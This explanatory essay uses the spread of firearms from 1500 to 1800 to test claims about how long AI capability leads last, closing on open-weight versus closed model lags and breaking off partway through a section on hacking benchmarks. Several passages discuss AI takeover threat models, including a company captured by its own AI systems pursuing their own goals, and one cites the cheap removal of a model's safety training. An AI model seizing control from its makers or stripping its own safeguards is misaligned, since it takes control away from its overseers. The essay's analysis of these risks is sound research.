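# Historical firearm diffusion as evidence on how quickly AI capability leads erode

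## What is being compared, and the argument that joins guns to AI

Between about 1500 and 1800, firearms spread from a few centres of manufacture to nearly every power that encountered them. Rulers bought guns, captured them, hired gunmakers and had their own smiths copy them. Some writers on artificial intelligence look to this kind of history to help answer how long a company or country with a much better AI system than anyone else would stay ahead, and whether it could use that time to gain control over the rest.

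### Guns around 1500

A matchlock is a shoulder gun fired by a smouldering cord. The shooter poured powder and a ball down the barrel, put a little more powder in a small pan at the side, and clamped the cord in a curved metal arm. Pulling the trigger lowered the cord into the pan, and the flash passed through a hole to the main charge. With the older hand cannon, the shooter had to hold the barrel while bringing a hot coal or rod to it, or find a helper. The matchlock let the shooter aim with both hands, though it could still fire only a shot or two a minute. "Arquebus" usually means the lighter kind and "musket" the heavier.

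Cast cannon came from a different trade. Founders poured molten bronze into a mould to make a barrel in one piece, whereas earlier smiths had bound together bars and hoops of wrought iron. The work was similar to bell-making, and some craftsmen worked in both trades. Martin Merz, who drew one of the earliest known matchlocks in his notebook, trained in a bell foundry before he became a master gunsmith in south-western Germany.

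Much of the early work on matchlocks happened in German-speaking towns and in Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic. King Manuel I of Portugal bought Bohemian matchlocks by the thousand and brought German gunsmiths to Lisbon, so Portugal had only just acquired the guns it carried to Asia. The Ottoman Empire was another centre of gunmaking, and its method of forging barrels reached the Indian port of Goa before the Portuguese did. Afonso de Albuquerque, who took Goa in 1510, wrote home that its smiths made guns as good as the Bohemian ones. Further east, people encountered the matchlock through trade, gifts and pirates, or in battle, as many Koreans did when Japan invaded in 1592.

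### Models, weights and compute

A modern AI model is a program that learns its behaviour from data. What it learns is stored in its weights, a very large set of numbers adjusted repeatedly during training. Compute is the computing power needed to train and run a model, which comes from chips, the software that manages them, and the data centres that house them. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability of its time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

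A trained model's weights are a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the files for their closed models, GPT-5 and Claude, and give customers access only through a service. Anyone can download the weights of open-weight models such as Meta's Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1. Once the file is out, nobody can recall it, and its new holders can change it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal on who should get access to which models, cites work by Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of an earlier Llama model with less than $200 of compute.

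A follower can also learn from a stronger model without holding its weights, by training its own model on the stronger model's outputs. This is called distillation. The closest parallel with guns is a smith who takes a captured musket apart. But a copied model file, unlike a single musket, can run on as many machines as its holder can find.

### Lead and lag

A lead is the distance between the most advanced holder of a technology and a named follower. It can be a distance in performance or in time, and a lead measured in time is a lag. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a personal web page, gives a plain formula for AI:

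lag = D − T

Here D is the date the follower released its model, and T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China, scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one number. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, which is the lag. But the best closed model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The formula measures how long GLM-5.2 took to reach an old level, not how long it will take to gain the remaining 9 points.

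An AI lead can be measured in time or in points on an index. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models since January 2026 trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points on its own index. The lag also depends on the skill being tested, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports one of six to seven months on tests of hacking ability.

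Performance figures on different scales are hard to compare. In October 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* reported a gap of around 3 percent between the two countries' top models. The next month, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave the leading Chinese model 47 points on the Artificial Analysis index and the leading American one 65. New releases and different yardsticks may explain much of the difference, but the two figures give very different impressions of the race.

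Nobody in 1550 kept an index of gun capability, so historians mostly work with dates. It is also not always clear that gunmakers in different regions were developing guns along the same path. The matchlocks that the Portuguese brought to East Asia had a fast "snap" lock, which European armies soon replaced with a cheaper and simpler one, but Japanese and Korean gunsmiths kept it. Malay makers chiselled their locks out of brass, which makes a poorer spring than iron, probably because iron rusted in the damp.

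The difference between a lead in ideas and a lead in clock time matters when progress speeds up. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about the future of AI, corrects his earlier argument, which had confused the two. (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage, explained below.) He pictures two identical cars joining a highway three seconds apart. As both accelerate, the distance between them (the lead in ideas) grows, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. If most of the push comes from a wind that blows on both cars alike, meaning discoveries open to everybody, the gap in time shrinks.

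### Three kinds of leader

The leader may be a firm, a state or an AI system acting for itself, and a lead means something different for each.

Most measurements of AI leads compare models made by firms. A lead between firms is not necessarily a lead between states, though commentators often treat it as one, as China Daily does. A government may be unable to direct its leading firm, and a state with slightly weaker models may put them to better use. The link between makers and states was also loose in the gun trade, where gunsmiths worked for foreign kings and the Portuguese crown got arms from Bohemian workshops.

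The size of the group in the lead also matters. Kokotajlo reports in his review that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher he had been arguing with, accepted that a major state might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. He was thinking of a company that captures its own government through lobbying and activism rather than by fighting it, and usually of one that its own AI systems had already taken over.

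That last case has no parallel in firearms, because a musket has no goals. An AI system that pursued its own goals would treat its makers as rivals, so the lag between two companies would be only part of what mattered.

### Four stages of adoption

The questions of when Japan got guns and when a country gets frontier AI each have several answers, so it helps to separate four stages.

A follower reaches first possession when it holds a working example. The usual date for Japan is 1543, when the lord of the island of Tanegashima acquired a gun from Portuguese travellers. In AI, anyone who downloaded R1 in January 2025 reached this stage with that model at once. A follower could get a closed model only through a leak or theft, and Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025.

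The first working copy is one that the follower makes. The lord's swordsmith, Yaita Kinbei, could forge the barrel but could not cut the screw thread for the plug that closed its rear end. According to the traditional account, which has gaps, a foreign smith came the next year and showed him how. This kind of skill, which is hard to write down and is passed on by working beside someone, is called tacit knowledge. The AI example is R1, which performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks. OpenAI had not published o1's weights, so R1 was not a copy of them.

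Making guns in large numbers takes materials and workshops as well as know-how. Sakai and Kunitomo became centres of Japanese gunmaking, and by the 1570s matchlocks were common across the country. An AI developer likewise needs chips to serve a model to many users and to train its successors. Tom's Hardware relayed a Reuters report that Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, had delayed its releases because it had less access to advanced chips.

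Effective use means the follower gets roughly as much from the technology as the leader does. By 1592 Japanese armies were combining musket volleys with attacks by swordsmen and pikemen. The evidence on AI is thinner. Bengio and colleagues found that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share probably remains below a tenth across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Those figures don't measure how much users gain from AI.

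Each stage has its own lag. In Japan, the first working copy took about a year and widespread ownership about thirty, so a writer could cite the same country as evidence of either a short lag or a long one.

### The argument

The argument that joins the two subjects runs as follows.

1. Rivals copied away early modern weapon leads within years or decades.
2. Copying, hiring and theft all have AI counterparts that work at least as fast.
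3. AI has no chokepoint that holds followers back for longer. (A chokepoint is an input that a follower needs, cannot easily make, and others can withhold.)
4. So AI leads will be short.
5. A short lead cannot be decisive.
6. So nobody can take control by being ahead.

An advantage is "decisive" here if it is large enough, for long enough, to give its holder lasting control over rivals. Kokotajlo's review adds that an advantage can be decisive even if its holder is too cautious or too ethical to use it.

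In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) paraphrases a similar argument that he had often heard, then disputes it. On that view, AI will resemble the Industrial Revolution: growth will be spread over many projects that trade with and steal from one another, rivals will stay only slightly behind the frontrunner, and coalitions will form against it. The six steps leave out these coalitions, and without them or some other support, step 5 is only an assertion.

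The steps also need different kinds of evidence. Historians can check the claim that rivals copied weapons quickly. The claims that AI has equally fast channels and no chokepoint are about the present, and the argument needs them to extend its conclusion from guns to AI. Even if all three claims are true, they show only that leads will be short. The claim that a short lead cannot be decisive needs its own support, and some of the people closest to the subject reject it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought it plausible that after a rapid burst of AI progress "a lead of mere months could be decisive". It also cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for the idea that a leader could turn a temporary lead into a durable one.

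### Who gains from each step

Even the sixteenth-century evidence comes from people with something at stake. Albuquerque praised Goan gunsmiths in letters to the king, for whom he had captured Goa, so he had reason to make the place sound valuable. The guns themselves offer some check on such letters, but few survive from Goa.

Companies on both sides of the market have a stake in claims about how quickly AI can be copied. Closed developers gain if governments treat distillation as a serious threat, while Chinese laboratories gain credit if their progress is their own. Tom's Hardware notes that several of these laboratories deny relying on distillation. Firms also disagree about open release, depending on their business models. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Anthropic and OpenAI favour closed models, while the chipmaker NVIDIA, Meta and the model-hosting company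 Hugging Face favour open ones. However, OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025.

Advanced chips are the obvious candidate for a chokepoint. *China's AI runs on American chips*, published by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, which focuses on large global problems, estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power and argues that Chinese developers could not keep up without American chips. Companies that sell those chips have a commercial reason to call export controls futile, and American developers who face Chinese competition have a commercial reason to say the controls work.

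The claim that the lead is short is useful to several parties who agree on little else. China Daily is a state newspaper, and a narrowing gap is good news for its owner. In Washington, David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", an argument against slowing down. Amodei wants to slow down, but he believes the size of the lead limits how much democracies can safely do so, and he therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and none of them seemed to have a clear answer.

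On the last two steps, anyone who cites being ahead to raise money or seek government help has a reason to say that a small lead matters a great deal. The same leader, facing regulators who worry about concentrated power, has a reason to say that being ahead gives it no control. People who oppose a race benefit from the claim that winning it by a few months would settle nothing. These interests are reasons to check the claims more carefully, but not to reject them, since an interested party may still be right.

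### What one class of cases can show

A set of similar cases shows that something can happen, and perhaps that it usually happened under the conditions of the time. Applying the result to AI requires reason to think that the conditions that produced it are present again.

Firearms are also an unusual case because they spread much faster than most goods of their period. Tea, coffee and cocoa, for example, took centuries to spread around the world. Using guns as the model for AI therefore selects for fast diffusion. The individual adoptions are also not independent. The matchlock reached Goa, Malacca, Japan, China and Korea along connected routes, often on the same ships or with the same pirates, so these five quick adoptions are weaker evidence than five separate tests would be.

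Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, draws a different lesson from the conquests of the same period. He argues that a modest advantage was sometimes enough for a small force to subdue a large one. He cautions that this does not prove anything about AI, "even if it is suggestive". The same caution applies to anyone reassured by how quickly smiths copied guns.

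AI may not belong in the same class as a weapon. *Engines of Power* (2021) compares it with electricity, a general-purpose technology that changed armies through many applications at once and also raised the output of the factories behind them. It argues that whether an army adopts a single weapon may depend on how well the weapon fits its tactics, budget and organisation. With a general-purpose technology, the advantage goes to armies that can draw on a strong industrial base in that technology, because the base helps with every application. If that is right, a rival could copy any one American AI model within months and still trail for much longer in what its armed forces can do with AI.

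## How long firearms took to spread

The argument's first step is that rivals erased early modern weapon leads within years or decades by copying the weapons. Dating the four stages of adoption tests that claim, but the result depends on the starting date. Japan made its own matchlocks within a year or two of buying its first ones, but half a century or more after the matchlock appeared in central Europe in the late fifteenth century. Nearly all of that longer lag passed before any Japanese lord owned a matchlock. The lags below start from the follower's first gun unless otherwise stated.

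### Japan

Most accounts of how guns came to Japan go back to one text, the *Teppōki* or "Account of Firearms". The Zen monk Bunshi Genshō wrote it in 1606 for Tanegashima Hisatoki, whose father Tokitaka had bought the guns. In Bunshi's telling, a ship with more than a hundred people aboard reached the island of Tanegashima in the eighth month of 1543. A Chinese passenger called Wufeng explained in writing that the strangers had come to barter. Tokitaka paid a very high price for two guns and had a retainer learn to mix the powder.

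The same text describes the smiths' trouble with the rear end of the barrel and the foreign blacksmith who solved it the next year. Bunshi adds that the smiths had already spent months on copies, and that the island then made several dozen guns "in a year or so".

Murai (2002), in *A Reconsideration of the Introduction of Firearms to Japan*, compares Bunshi's text with Chinese and European records and concludes that Bunshi's dates are a year late. António Galvão, a former Portuguese governor in the Spice Islands, wrote in 1563 that three Portuguese deserters left Siam on a Chinese junk in 1542 and drifted to Japan. A Spanish trader described two Portuguese visits to the islands south of Japan, which he had learned about in the Spice Islands in late 1544. The news needed time to travel, so the visits probably took place in 1542 and 1543. Bunshi also describes two visits in successive years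 but dates them to 1543 and 1544, so moving both back a year makes the accounts agree.

Murai also relies on an inconsistency that the historian Li Xianzhang found in Bunshi's text. Bunshi wrote that a retainer, Matsushita Gorōsaburō, had a gun aboard a ship that left for China in 1544. If the blacksmith arrived only that year, the island had no locally made guns until 1545. The dates conflict only if Matsushita was not carrying one of the two original guns, which Tokitaka kept as household treasures.

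Murai has doubts about his own solution. Matsushita appears in no other source and may never have existed. The passage that mentions him also says guns reached the Kantō, the region around modern Tokyo, by about 1545, while other records show them in use there only in the 1560s. Without Matsushita, the case for 1542 rests on the European accounts. Murai moves both visits by one year, so the dispute does not change the time between the first guns and the first copies.

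Who carried the guns matters more. Many Japanese reference works describe a Portuguese ship stranded on the island. Murai argues that the ship was a junk belonging to Wang Zhi, a Chinese smuggler who also used the name Wufeng and later led a pirate fleet. His cargoes included saltpetre and sulphur, two of the three ingredients of gunpowder. A Chinese text of 1565 dates his first trading voyage to Japan to 1545, which seems to rule him out, but Murai thinks the text means his first visit to the port of Hakata.

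The historian Udagawa Takehisa stresses the role of pirates and argues that guns may have entered Japan by several routes, which he traces using Korean court records. Murai accepts that Asian traders were important, but objects that Udagawa treats a general Korean word for firearms as if it meant the matchlock.

Some chronicles put guns in Japan well before any Portuguese visit. *The Impact of Firearms on Japanese Warfare, 1543–98* (Brown, 1948) cites one in which a priest returning from China presented a gun to the lord Hōjō Ujitsuna in 1510, but notes general agreement that armies did not use guns extensively until the end of the Tenbun era (1532–54). The earlier weapons were probably Chinese-style handguns without a lock. Japan was one of the fastest adopters on record if only matchlocks count, but if the earlier guns count too, it had guns for a generation and made little use of them.

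Japanese smiths at Negoro, Sakai and Kunitomo began making matchlocks, by one account as early as 1545. For some years the guns were still rare enough to be gifts between lords. In 1552 the shogun Ashikaga Yoshiteru gave one to Uesugi Kenshin to win his loyalty. By 1555 Takeda Shingen could supply a single castle with 300 muskets, according to a temple chronicle that Brown cites. In 1561 the Ōtomo family reportedly brought 1,200 to the fighting at Moji castle. The Portuguese traveller Fernão Mendes Pinto put the number of guns in Japan at 300,000 in 1556, but Brown doubts that he had reliable statistics. By the 1570s guns were widely owned.

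In *Biting the Bullet*, the historian Stephen Turnbull finds that Japan's lords adopted guns haphazardly. Many tried them and then neglected them or used them badly, and the warlord Oda Nobunaga himself had mixed success. Turnbull finds that until the battle of Nagashino in 1575, every action that involved guns took place at a defended position, and the records almost never mention guns in open battle. He disputes the usual story that the lords took up guns eagerly and learned to use them well, which rests on Nagashino, where Nobunaga supposedly put 3,000 gunners in three ranks that fired in turn. The words that chroniclers used for guns, projectiles and wounds make the evidence harder to interpret.

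The usual story of Nagashino is also in doubt. Nobunaga probably had fewer guns than traditionally reported, and some of his officers took command of their gunners only days before the battle, which left little time to train the men to fire in turns.

Turnbull's evidence puts effective use of guns in the field at 1575 or later, at least thirty years after first possession. Before then, guns were useful for shooting from behind walls, where their slowness mattered less. In 1591, the ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi still asked the Shimazu family to bring as many men with bows as with muskets to the invasion of Korea, 1,500 of each.

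### Korea and China

In 1589 a Japanese envoy gave the Korean court some matchlocks, which it sent to the armoury. According to a Korean account quoted by Murai, this was how such guns first came to the country. Korean arsenal workers may have seen matchlocks earlier, through a Chinese castaway in the 1540s and Japanese visitors in the 1550s, but the descriptions are too vague to be sure. Korea apparently made no use of the guns in the three years before the Japanese invasion of 1592. Brown cites a study which found that Korean soldiers met the invaders with flails, tridents and arrows.

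The invasion changed that within a year. In 1593 King Sŏnjo founded the Military Training Agency, a standing force built around musketeers. It had 500 men in 1593, 2,000 by the end of the war in 1598, 4,000 by 1616 and 6,350 by 1658, according to an essay on a UCLA site about Korean history. Korea was also learning to make matchlocks during the war.

The growth was less smooth than those figures suggest. According to Lee's *Injo's 'Princess Flight'... The Musket Technology Developed by Yi Gwal's Rebellion*, fighting within Korea in 1624 almost emptied the agency's stores, and officials could buy only about 200 matchlocks on the market. One official, Yi Seo, asked for 2,000 guns and 3,000 bows to arm 5,000 soldiers, but the devastated kingdom could not provide them. King Injo then pushed for mass production, 35 years after the guns had gone into the armoury.

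Korea sent musketeers north in 1654 and 1658 to fight Cossacks on the Amur river. *Big heads and buddhist demons* (Kang, 2014) links these expeditions to a "Korean musketry revolution". If they mark effective use, the lag from 1589 is 65 years. Counting the wartime units of the 1590s as effective would reduce it to less than ten years.

Chinese soldiers had used handguns, usually short barrels on the end of a pole, on a large scale since the early Ming dynasty, which began in 1368. Noordam (2026), in *The survival of the Chinese handgun in the late Ming, c. 1550–1644*, dates the capture of matchlocks from Chinese and Japanese sea raiders to the middle of the sixteenth century. One commander took a Japanese gun expert prisoner in 1548, and imperial workshops later made matchlocks by the thousand. The general Qi Jiguang raised a militia to fight the raiders on the south-east coast. His manual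 of 1560 shows matchlock men firing continuous volleys, with no handguns in the formation.

It took perhaps twelve years to get from capture to an organised tactic, faster than anything in Japan. Then Qi took command of about 100,000 troops on the northern frontier, where he wanted half the infantry gunners to carry matchlocks and the other half handguns. Officers there preferred the bow, and he apparently lacked the authority to overrule them. He complained that his men would not hold the gun to the cheek or use the sights, and blamed their attachment to the handgun on stupidity and impatience.

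During a rebellion in the south-west that ended in 1600, the army ordered 1,500 new matchlocks and 1,000 "three-eyed guns", a popular handgun with three barrels. Reports from the campaign mention far more three-eyed guns than matchlocks. A historian could therefore date effective use of matchlocks in China to 1560, for a militia in the south-east, or say that the Ming army as a whole never completed the switch to matchlocks.

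### The Ottomans and the Mughals

The Ottomans took far longer to benefit much from guns, though they started a century and a half earlier. *The effects of the gunpowder technology in the demise of the frontier lords* (Simsir 2022) follows the view that Serbian troops serving with the Ottomans probably introduced firearms in 1386. Johann Schiltberger, a crusader the Ottomans captured in 1396, wrote that Sultan Bayezid I ordered up "arquebuses". That word comes from a nineteenth-century English translation, and matchlocks did not yet exist, so these must have been simpler weapons. Ottoman armies also brought primitive cannon to the siege of Constantinople between 1394 and 1402. Yet in 1430 they took Thessaloniki with ladders, siege towers and archers, and their guns contributed little.

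In 1442 the Hungarian commander John Hunyadi defeated a large Ottoman army with the help of a mobile fortress of war wagons carrying guns and crossbows, which he had adapted from Bohemian rebels. Simsir argues that the Ottomans greatly improved their own firearms after the battle of Varna in 1444. In 1453 their cannon broke down the walls of Constantinople, 67 years after their probable first contact with firearms. In *War-Winning Weapons* (2014), Gábor Ágoston was still asking how much gunpowder contributed to Ottoman victories from that siege to the battle of Mohács in 1526. Shoulder guns spread more slowly than cannon. Most janissaries, the sultan's standing infantry, did not carry firearms until the second half of the sixteenth century.

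The Ottomans were, however, ahead of most of Europe in using volley fire, in which ranks of soldiers shoot by turns. *A Contribution to the Military Revolution Debate* (Börekçi, 2006) identifies a painting from about 1605 that shows janissaries using the method in combat in 1597, and a chronicle that describes them drilling it in full battle formation during a campaign in 1605. Two Dutch commanders had worked out the same method in 1594, but no western army used it in action before the 1620s, except perhaps the Dutch in 1600. The Ottomans had therefore had guns for two centuries before the first of these records of volley fire, but they were not two centuries behind any other army.

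The Mughals fit the four stages badly because their founder brought the guns with him. Babur wrote in his memoirs that his matchlock men attacked the fort of Bajaur, in today's Pakistan, in 1519, and that the defenders had never seen such weapons. In 1526 he put matchlocks and cannon behind a line of carts at Panipat, near Delhi, and defeated a much larger army. His master gunner cast a big gun at Agra the same year. Counting from Bajaur, the stages from first possession to effective use took about seven years.

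Other parts of India had guns earlier, as the Goan smiths show, so no single date fits the whole subcontinent. Large-scale production of matchlocks for the Mughal army took place mainly under Akbar (reigned 1556–1605), and cavalry remained the army's most prestigious arm long after that.

### Two regions that bought their guns

In 1609 the French explorer Samuel de Champlain shot at a Mohawk force beside what is now Lake Champlain. The Mohawk and the other nations of the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, began buying guns in quantity about thirty years later, mostly from Dutch traders on the Hudson river. In 1648 and 1649 they used them in the campaigns that broke up the Wendat (Huron) confederacy. Native smiths in the north-east learned to repair guns and cast shot, but nobody there made barrels on any scale. The Haudenosaunee went from buying guns in quantity to using them effectively in about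 ten years and never passed through the two middle stages.

Trade spread firearms much more slowly on the West African coast. Portuguese soldiers carried matchlocks there by the early sixteenth century, and African carvers depicted the guns in sculptures and salt-cellars. But the Church forbade the sale of weapons to non-Christians, and Portuguese traders mostly kept guns out of their cargoes. Dutch and English merchants began selling them in bulk in the mid-seventeenth century, and by about 1700 Akwamu and Asante, two states in what is now Ghana, had armies in which musketeers played a leading part. Local smiths repaired guns and sometimes made parts, but the region depended on imports.

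### The seven cases side by side

The table gives dates, with the lag from first possession in brackets. Dates marked "General histories" in the last column come from the broad literature on the region and are accurate to about a decade.

| Case | First possession | First working copy | Production in quantity | Effective use | Sources and main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottomans | 1386, probably | Unknown; by 1453 at the latest | After 1444 | Sieges by 1453 (67 years); volleys by 1597–1605 | Simsir, Börekçi; early terms for guns are vague |
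| Mughal India | By 1519 | Cannon in 1526 (7 years) | Matchlocks mainly after 1556 (about 40 years) | 1526 (7 years) | General histories; other Indian states had guns earlier |
| Ming China | Matchlocks by about 1548 | Soon after 1548 | 1550s (about 10 years) | 1560 on the south-east coast (12 years); incomplete in the north | Noordam; the first matchlocks may have come earlier |
| Japan | 1542 or 1543 | 1543–45 (1–2 years) | 1550s–1570s (10–30 years) | Behind walls by the 1550s; in the field from 1575 (over 30 years) | Murai, Brown, *Biting the Bullet*; older guns may have come before 1543 |
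| Korea | 1589 | During the war of 1592–98 (3–9 years) | After 1624 (35 years or more) | 1590s or 1654 (up to 65 years) | Murai, UCLA, Lee, Kang; possible contact from the 1540s |
| North-eastern North America | Late 1630s in quantity | None on any scale | None; imports | 1640s (about 10 years) | General histories; a few people owned guns earlier |
| West African coast | Early 1500s, in small numbers | Repairs and parts, rarely whole guns | Little; imports in bulk from about 1650 | By about 1700 (up to 200 years) | General histories; dates vary between states |

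### Why the lags differed

War explains much of how quickly firearms spread. *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a text from Japan's transport and tourism ministry (MLIT), calls the fighting of the sixteenth century "the perfect environment" for the new weapon. Börekçi makes a similar argument about the frontier between the Ottomans and the Habsburgs, the dynasty that ruled Austria, where commanders in a "hot war" were the first to see what the enemy had changed and had to respond quickly. Korea comes close to a controlled test, because it had matchlocks before the invasion but only the invasion led it to create a musketeer army.

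Demand for guns could also fall sharply. After 1603 the Tokugawa shoguns ended Japan's civil wars and restricted who could make and own weapons. The shogunate paid gunsmiths in one leading centre a stipend whether or not they made guns, which kept them from selling guns without permission. Sakai's smiths made 3,883 guns in 1653 but only a small fraction of that by about 1700.

Ming troops in northern China fought constantly but kept their handguns rather than switching to matchlocks, so war alone does not explain how quickly firearms spread. Noordam collects the reasons officers gave at the time. Wang Minghe, who had served on several frontiers, wrote that the cold wind on the steppe blew away the match and the priming powder. After three quick shots, the barrel overheated and had to be cooled with a damp cloth. Mongol cavalry closed in quickly, and a man with an empty matchlock had nothing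 to fight with, whereas a three-eyed handgun made a good club. A matchlock also cost 26 grams of silver, against about 15.5 for a three-eyed gun, though Noordam finds nobody who gave price as a reason.

Army rules also hindered the spread of firearms. Soldiers earned rewards by collecting enemy heads, but matchlock men killed at a distance and could not leave their ranks to fetch the heads. Several officials suggested having unit commanders record kills.

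Historians disagree about how steppe warfare affected Chinese gun design. The historian Kenneth Chase argued earlier that fighting an enemy on horseback made fast-firing, short-range guns a sensible choice but held back Chinese gun design. Noordam argues that it pushed gun design forward. Chinese infantry had practised volleys with handguns since the late fourteenth century, long before Europeans did so with matchlocks. Early in the seventeenth century, officials in the north-west proposed replacing the three barrels of the three-eyed gun with a single barrel twice as long, which soldiers could still use as a club. A manual that survives in a copy from 1632 shows a breech-loading matchlock with a bayonet, earlier than any known military mention of a bayonet in Europe.

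This is good evidence that Ming designers were working on a different problem, and that it is wrong to call some of what they made "behind". It is weaker evidence about what soldiers carried, because a contemporary encyclopedia described the single-barrelled gun as rare and nobody knows how many of the breech-loaders were made.

Ágoston attributes Muslim states' choices about adopting firearms to political and military elites, and rejects older writers' view that religious conservatism slowed adoption. Muslim Heritage's *A New Book on the Ottoman Military History* quotes the passage. In *Firearms and Military Adaptation*, he adds that the Ottomans improved the weapons they acquired and made enough arms and munitions to supply themselves. The case of northern China supports his view of elites, because officers there could keep the bow against their own general's wishes.

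The means of supply also affected how quickly firearms spread. The Haudenosaunee could get guns by trading furs with a willing seller, which was faster than building a gunmaking industry. But this left them dependent on that seller and on powder they could not make.

### Which cases get counted

The famous cases are those where guns arrived and mattered, which makes adoption look faster and smoother than it was. The text behind the Japanese story is an example of this bias, since Bunshi wrote it for the family that owned the first guns. Many kingdoms in maritime Asia held large arsenals of rotting muskets that were generations out of date. These kingdoms attract far less attention, though they had clearly acquired guns but stopped short of using them effectively.

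Firearms also spread unevenly in Europe. The first record of a handgun in Poland dates from 1410, but in the 1470s fewer than one in a hundred mercenary infantrymen there had one. Pay lists show that 27 percent of the shooters had firearms in 1496 and more than 80 percent in 1500. Polish adoption therefore seems to have taken nearly a century if measured from the first recorded handgun, but only a decade if measured from the 1490s alone.

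The choice of event also affects the measured lag elsewhere. Brown wrote of "radical developments" in Japanese warfare soon after the Portuguese brought their guns, while Turnbull, looking at many of the same battles, saw lords abandon guns and later take them up again. Kim and Yun (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Recent Discussions on Late Joseon Military History*, compare Korean and English-speaking scholars' views on whether Korea had a European-style military revolution. A historian writing for Age of Revolutions (2026) looks beyond armies to crime and public order in Europe, where handgun use grew "over decades" and lasted for centuries. None of these standards is wrong, but combining one historian's date for a first copy with another's date for a social transformation can produce almost any lag.

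### The range at each stage

Routes and sellers largely determined when a follower first got guns. The matchlock reached Goa within a few decades of its invention and Korea after about a century. Once they had a gun to copy, smiths in Japan took one or two years to make a working version, and the other followers that made their own matchlocks seem to have taken less than ten. Smiths spent most of that time on details such as the closed breech, and help from a foreign smith shortened it.

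Producing firearms in quantity took roughly ten to forty years in China, Japan, Korea and Mughal India, and nearly sixty or longer for the Ottomans. Learning to use them effectively took about ten years in the fastest cases (Babur's army, the Haudenosaunee and Qi's militia), but more than sixty for the Ottomans and, by a strict definition of effective use, for Korea. The West African coast was slowest, at up to 200 years, and for most of that time the Portuguese sold few guns there. The need for drill and a steady supply of powder explains part of that delay.

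So the first step holds up well if "copied" means making the weapon. If it means fighting as well with it, "decades" is more accurate than "years" in most cases. Rivals that caught up could also fall behind again. European armies replaced the matchlock with the flintlock, which needed no burning cord, in the decades around 1700. Japan's smiths had matched the Portuguese gun within two years of seeing it, but they were still making matchlocks in the 1850s.

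## How long AI leads last

Historians of firearms estimate lags from chronicles, pay lists and a few surviving guns, but AI researchers can measure them in months because they have release dates and test scores for hundreds of models. Most estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models three to seven months behind the best closed ones. The estimated lag depends on the test and on how close the follower's score must be to count as caught up.

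The gap between open and closed models often serves as a proxy for the gap between China and the United States, because the leading closed models are American and the strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese. The proxy is imperfect because Alibaba offers some of its largest Qwen models only through its own service. These lags come closest to measuring the first working copy, one of the four stages of adoption. They show when a follower has a model that scores as well as the leader's once did, but not how many people the model can serve or what those people gain from it.

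### Counting the months

yaroslavvb's formula, D − T, counts the months since a leader first reached the follower's score, but every score has a margin of error. On the index kept by Epoch AI, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V2 scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126. Epoch AI treated the one-point difference as noise and counted DeepSeek-V2 as having caught up after about 14 months.

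In October 2025 Epoch AI applied this rule to the period since January 2023. The lag is the number of months open models took to match the best closed model's score, and the gap is the difference in points between the best closed and best open models on the same date. The average lag was 3.5 months, which Epoch AI gives as "3 months" in its headline, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3. The average gap was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. The lead disappeared at one point in 2024, when Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but OpenAI's o1-mini then reopened it.

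For the period from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI used a more detailed procedure. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest score so far and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To test this, it repeatedly drew test results at random and recalculated both models' scores. The open model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in as few as 5 percent of the draws.

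By this rule the average lag was four months. Requiring the open model to have the higher score would make it six, a bigger difference than the change in the estimate since October. Epoch AI calls the new gap slightly larger than the old one, but four months is well inside the earlier study's interval, and the two studies used different procedures.

A lag averaged over days also differs from a lag measured on the day a model comes out. If the leader keeps improving, a follower's lag grows by a day every day until its next release, then drops. yaroslavvb's 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 is the lag at release, when it is lowest.

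All of these methods measure only leads that have already been closed. The lags from early 2026 therefore describe leads that opened in 2025 or soon after, and the next lead may last longer or shorter.

### One model, several lags

Tests of hacking ability mostly give longer lags than general indexes. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public comparison of this kind, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It covers 70 short tasks, from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need over ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February, which is a lag of four months.

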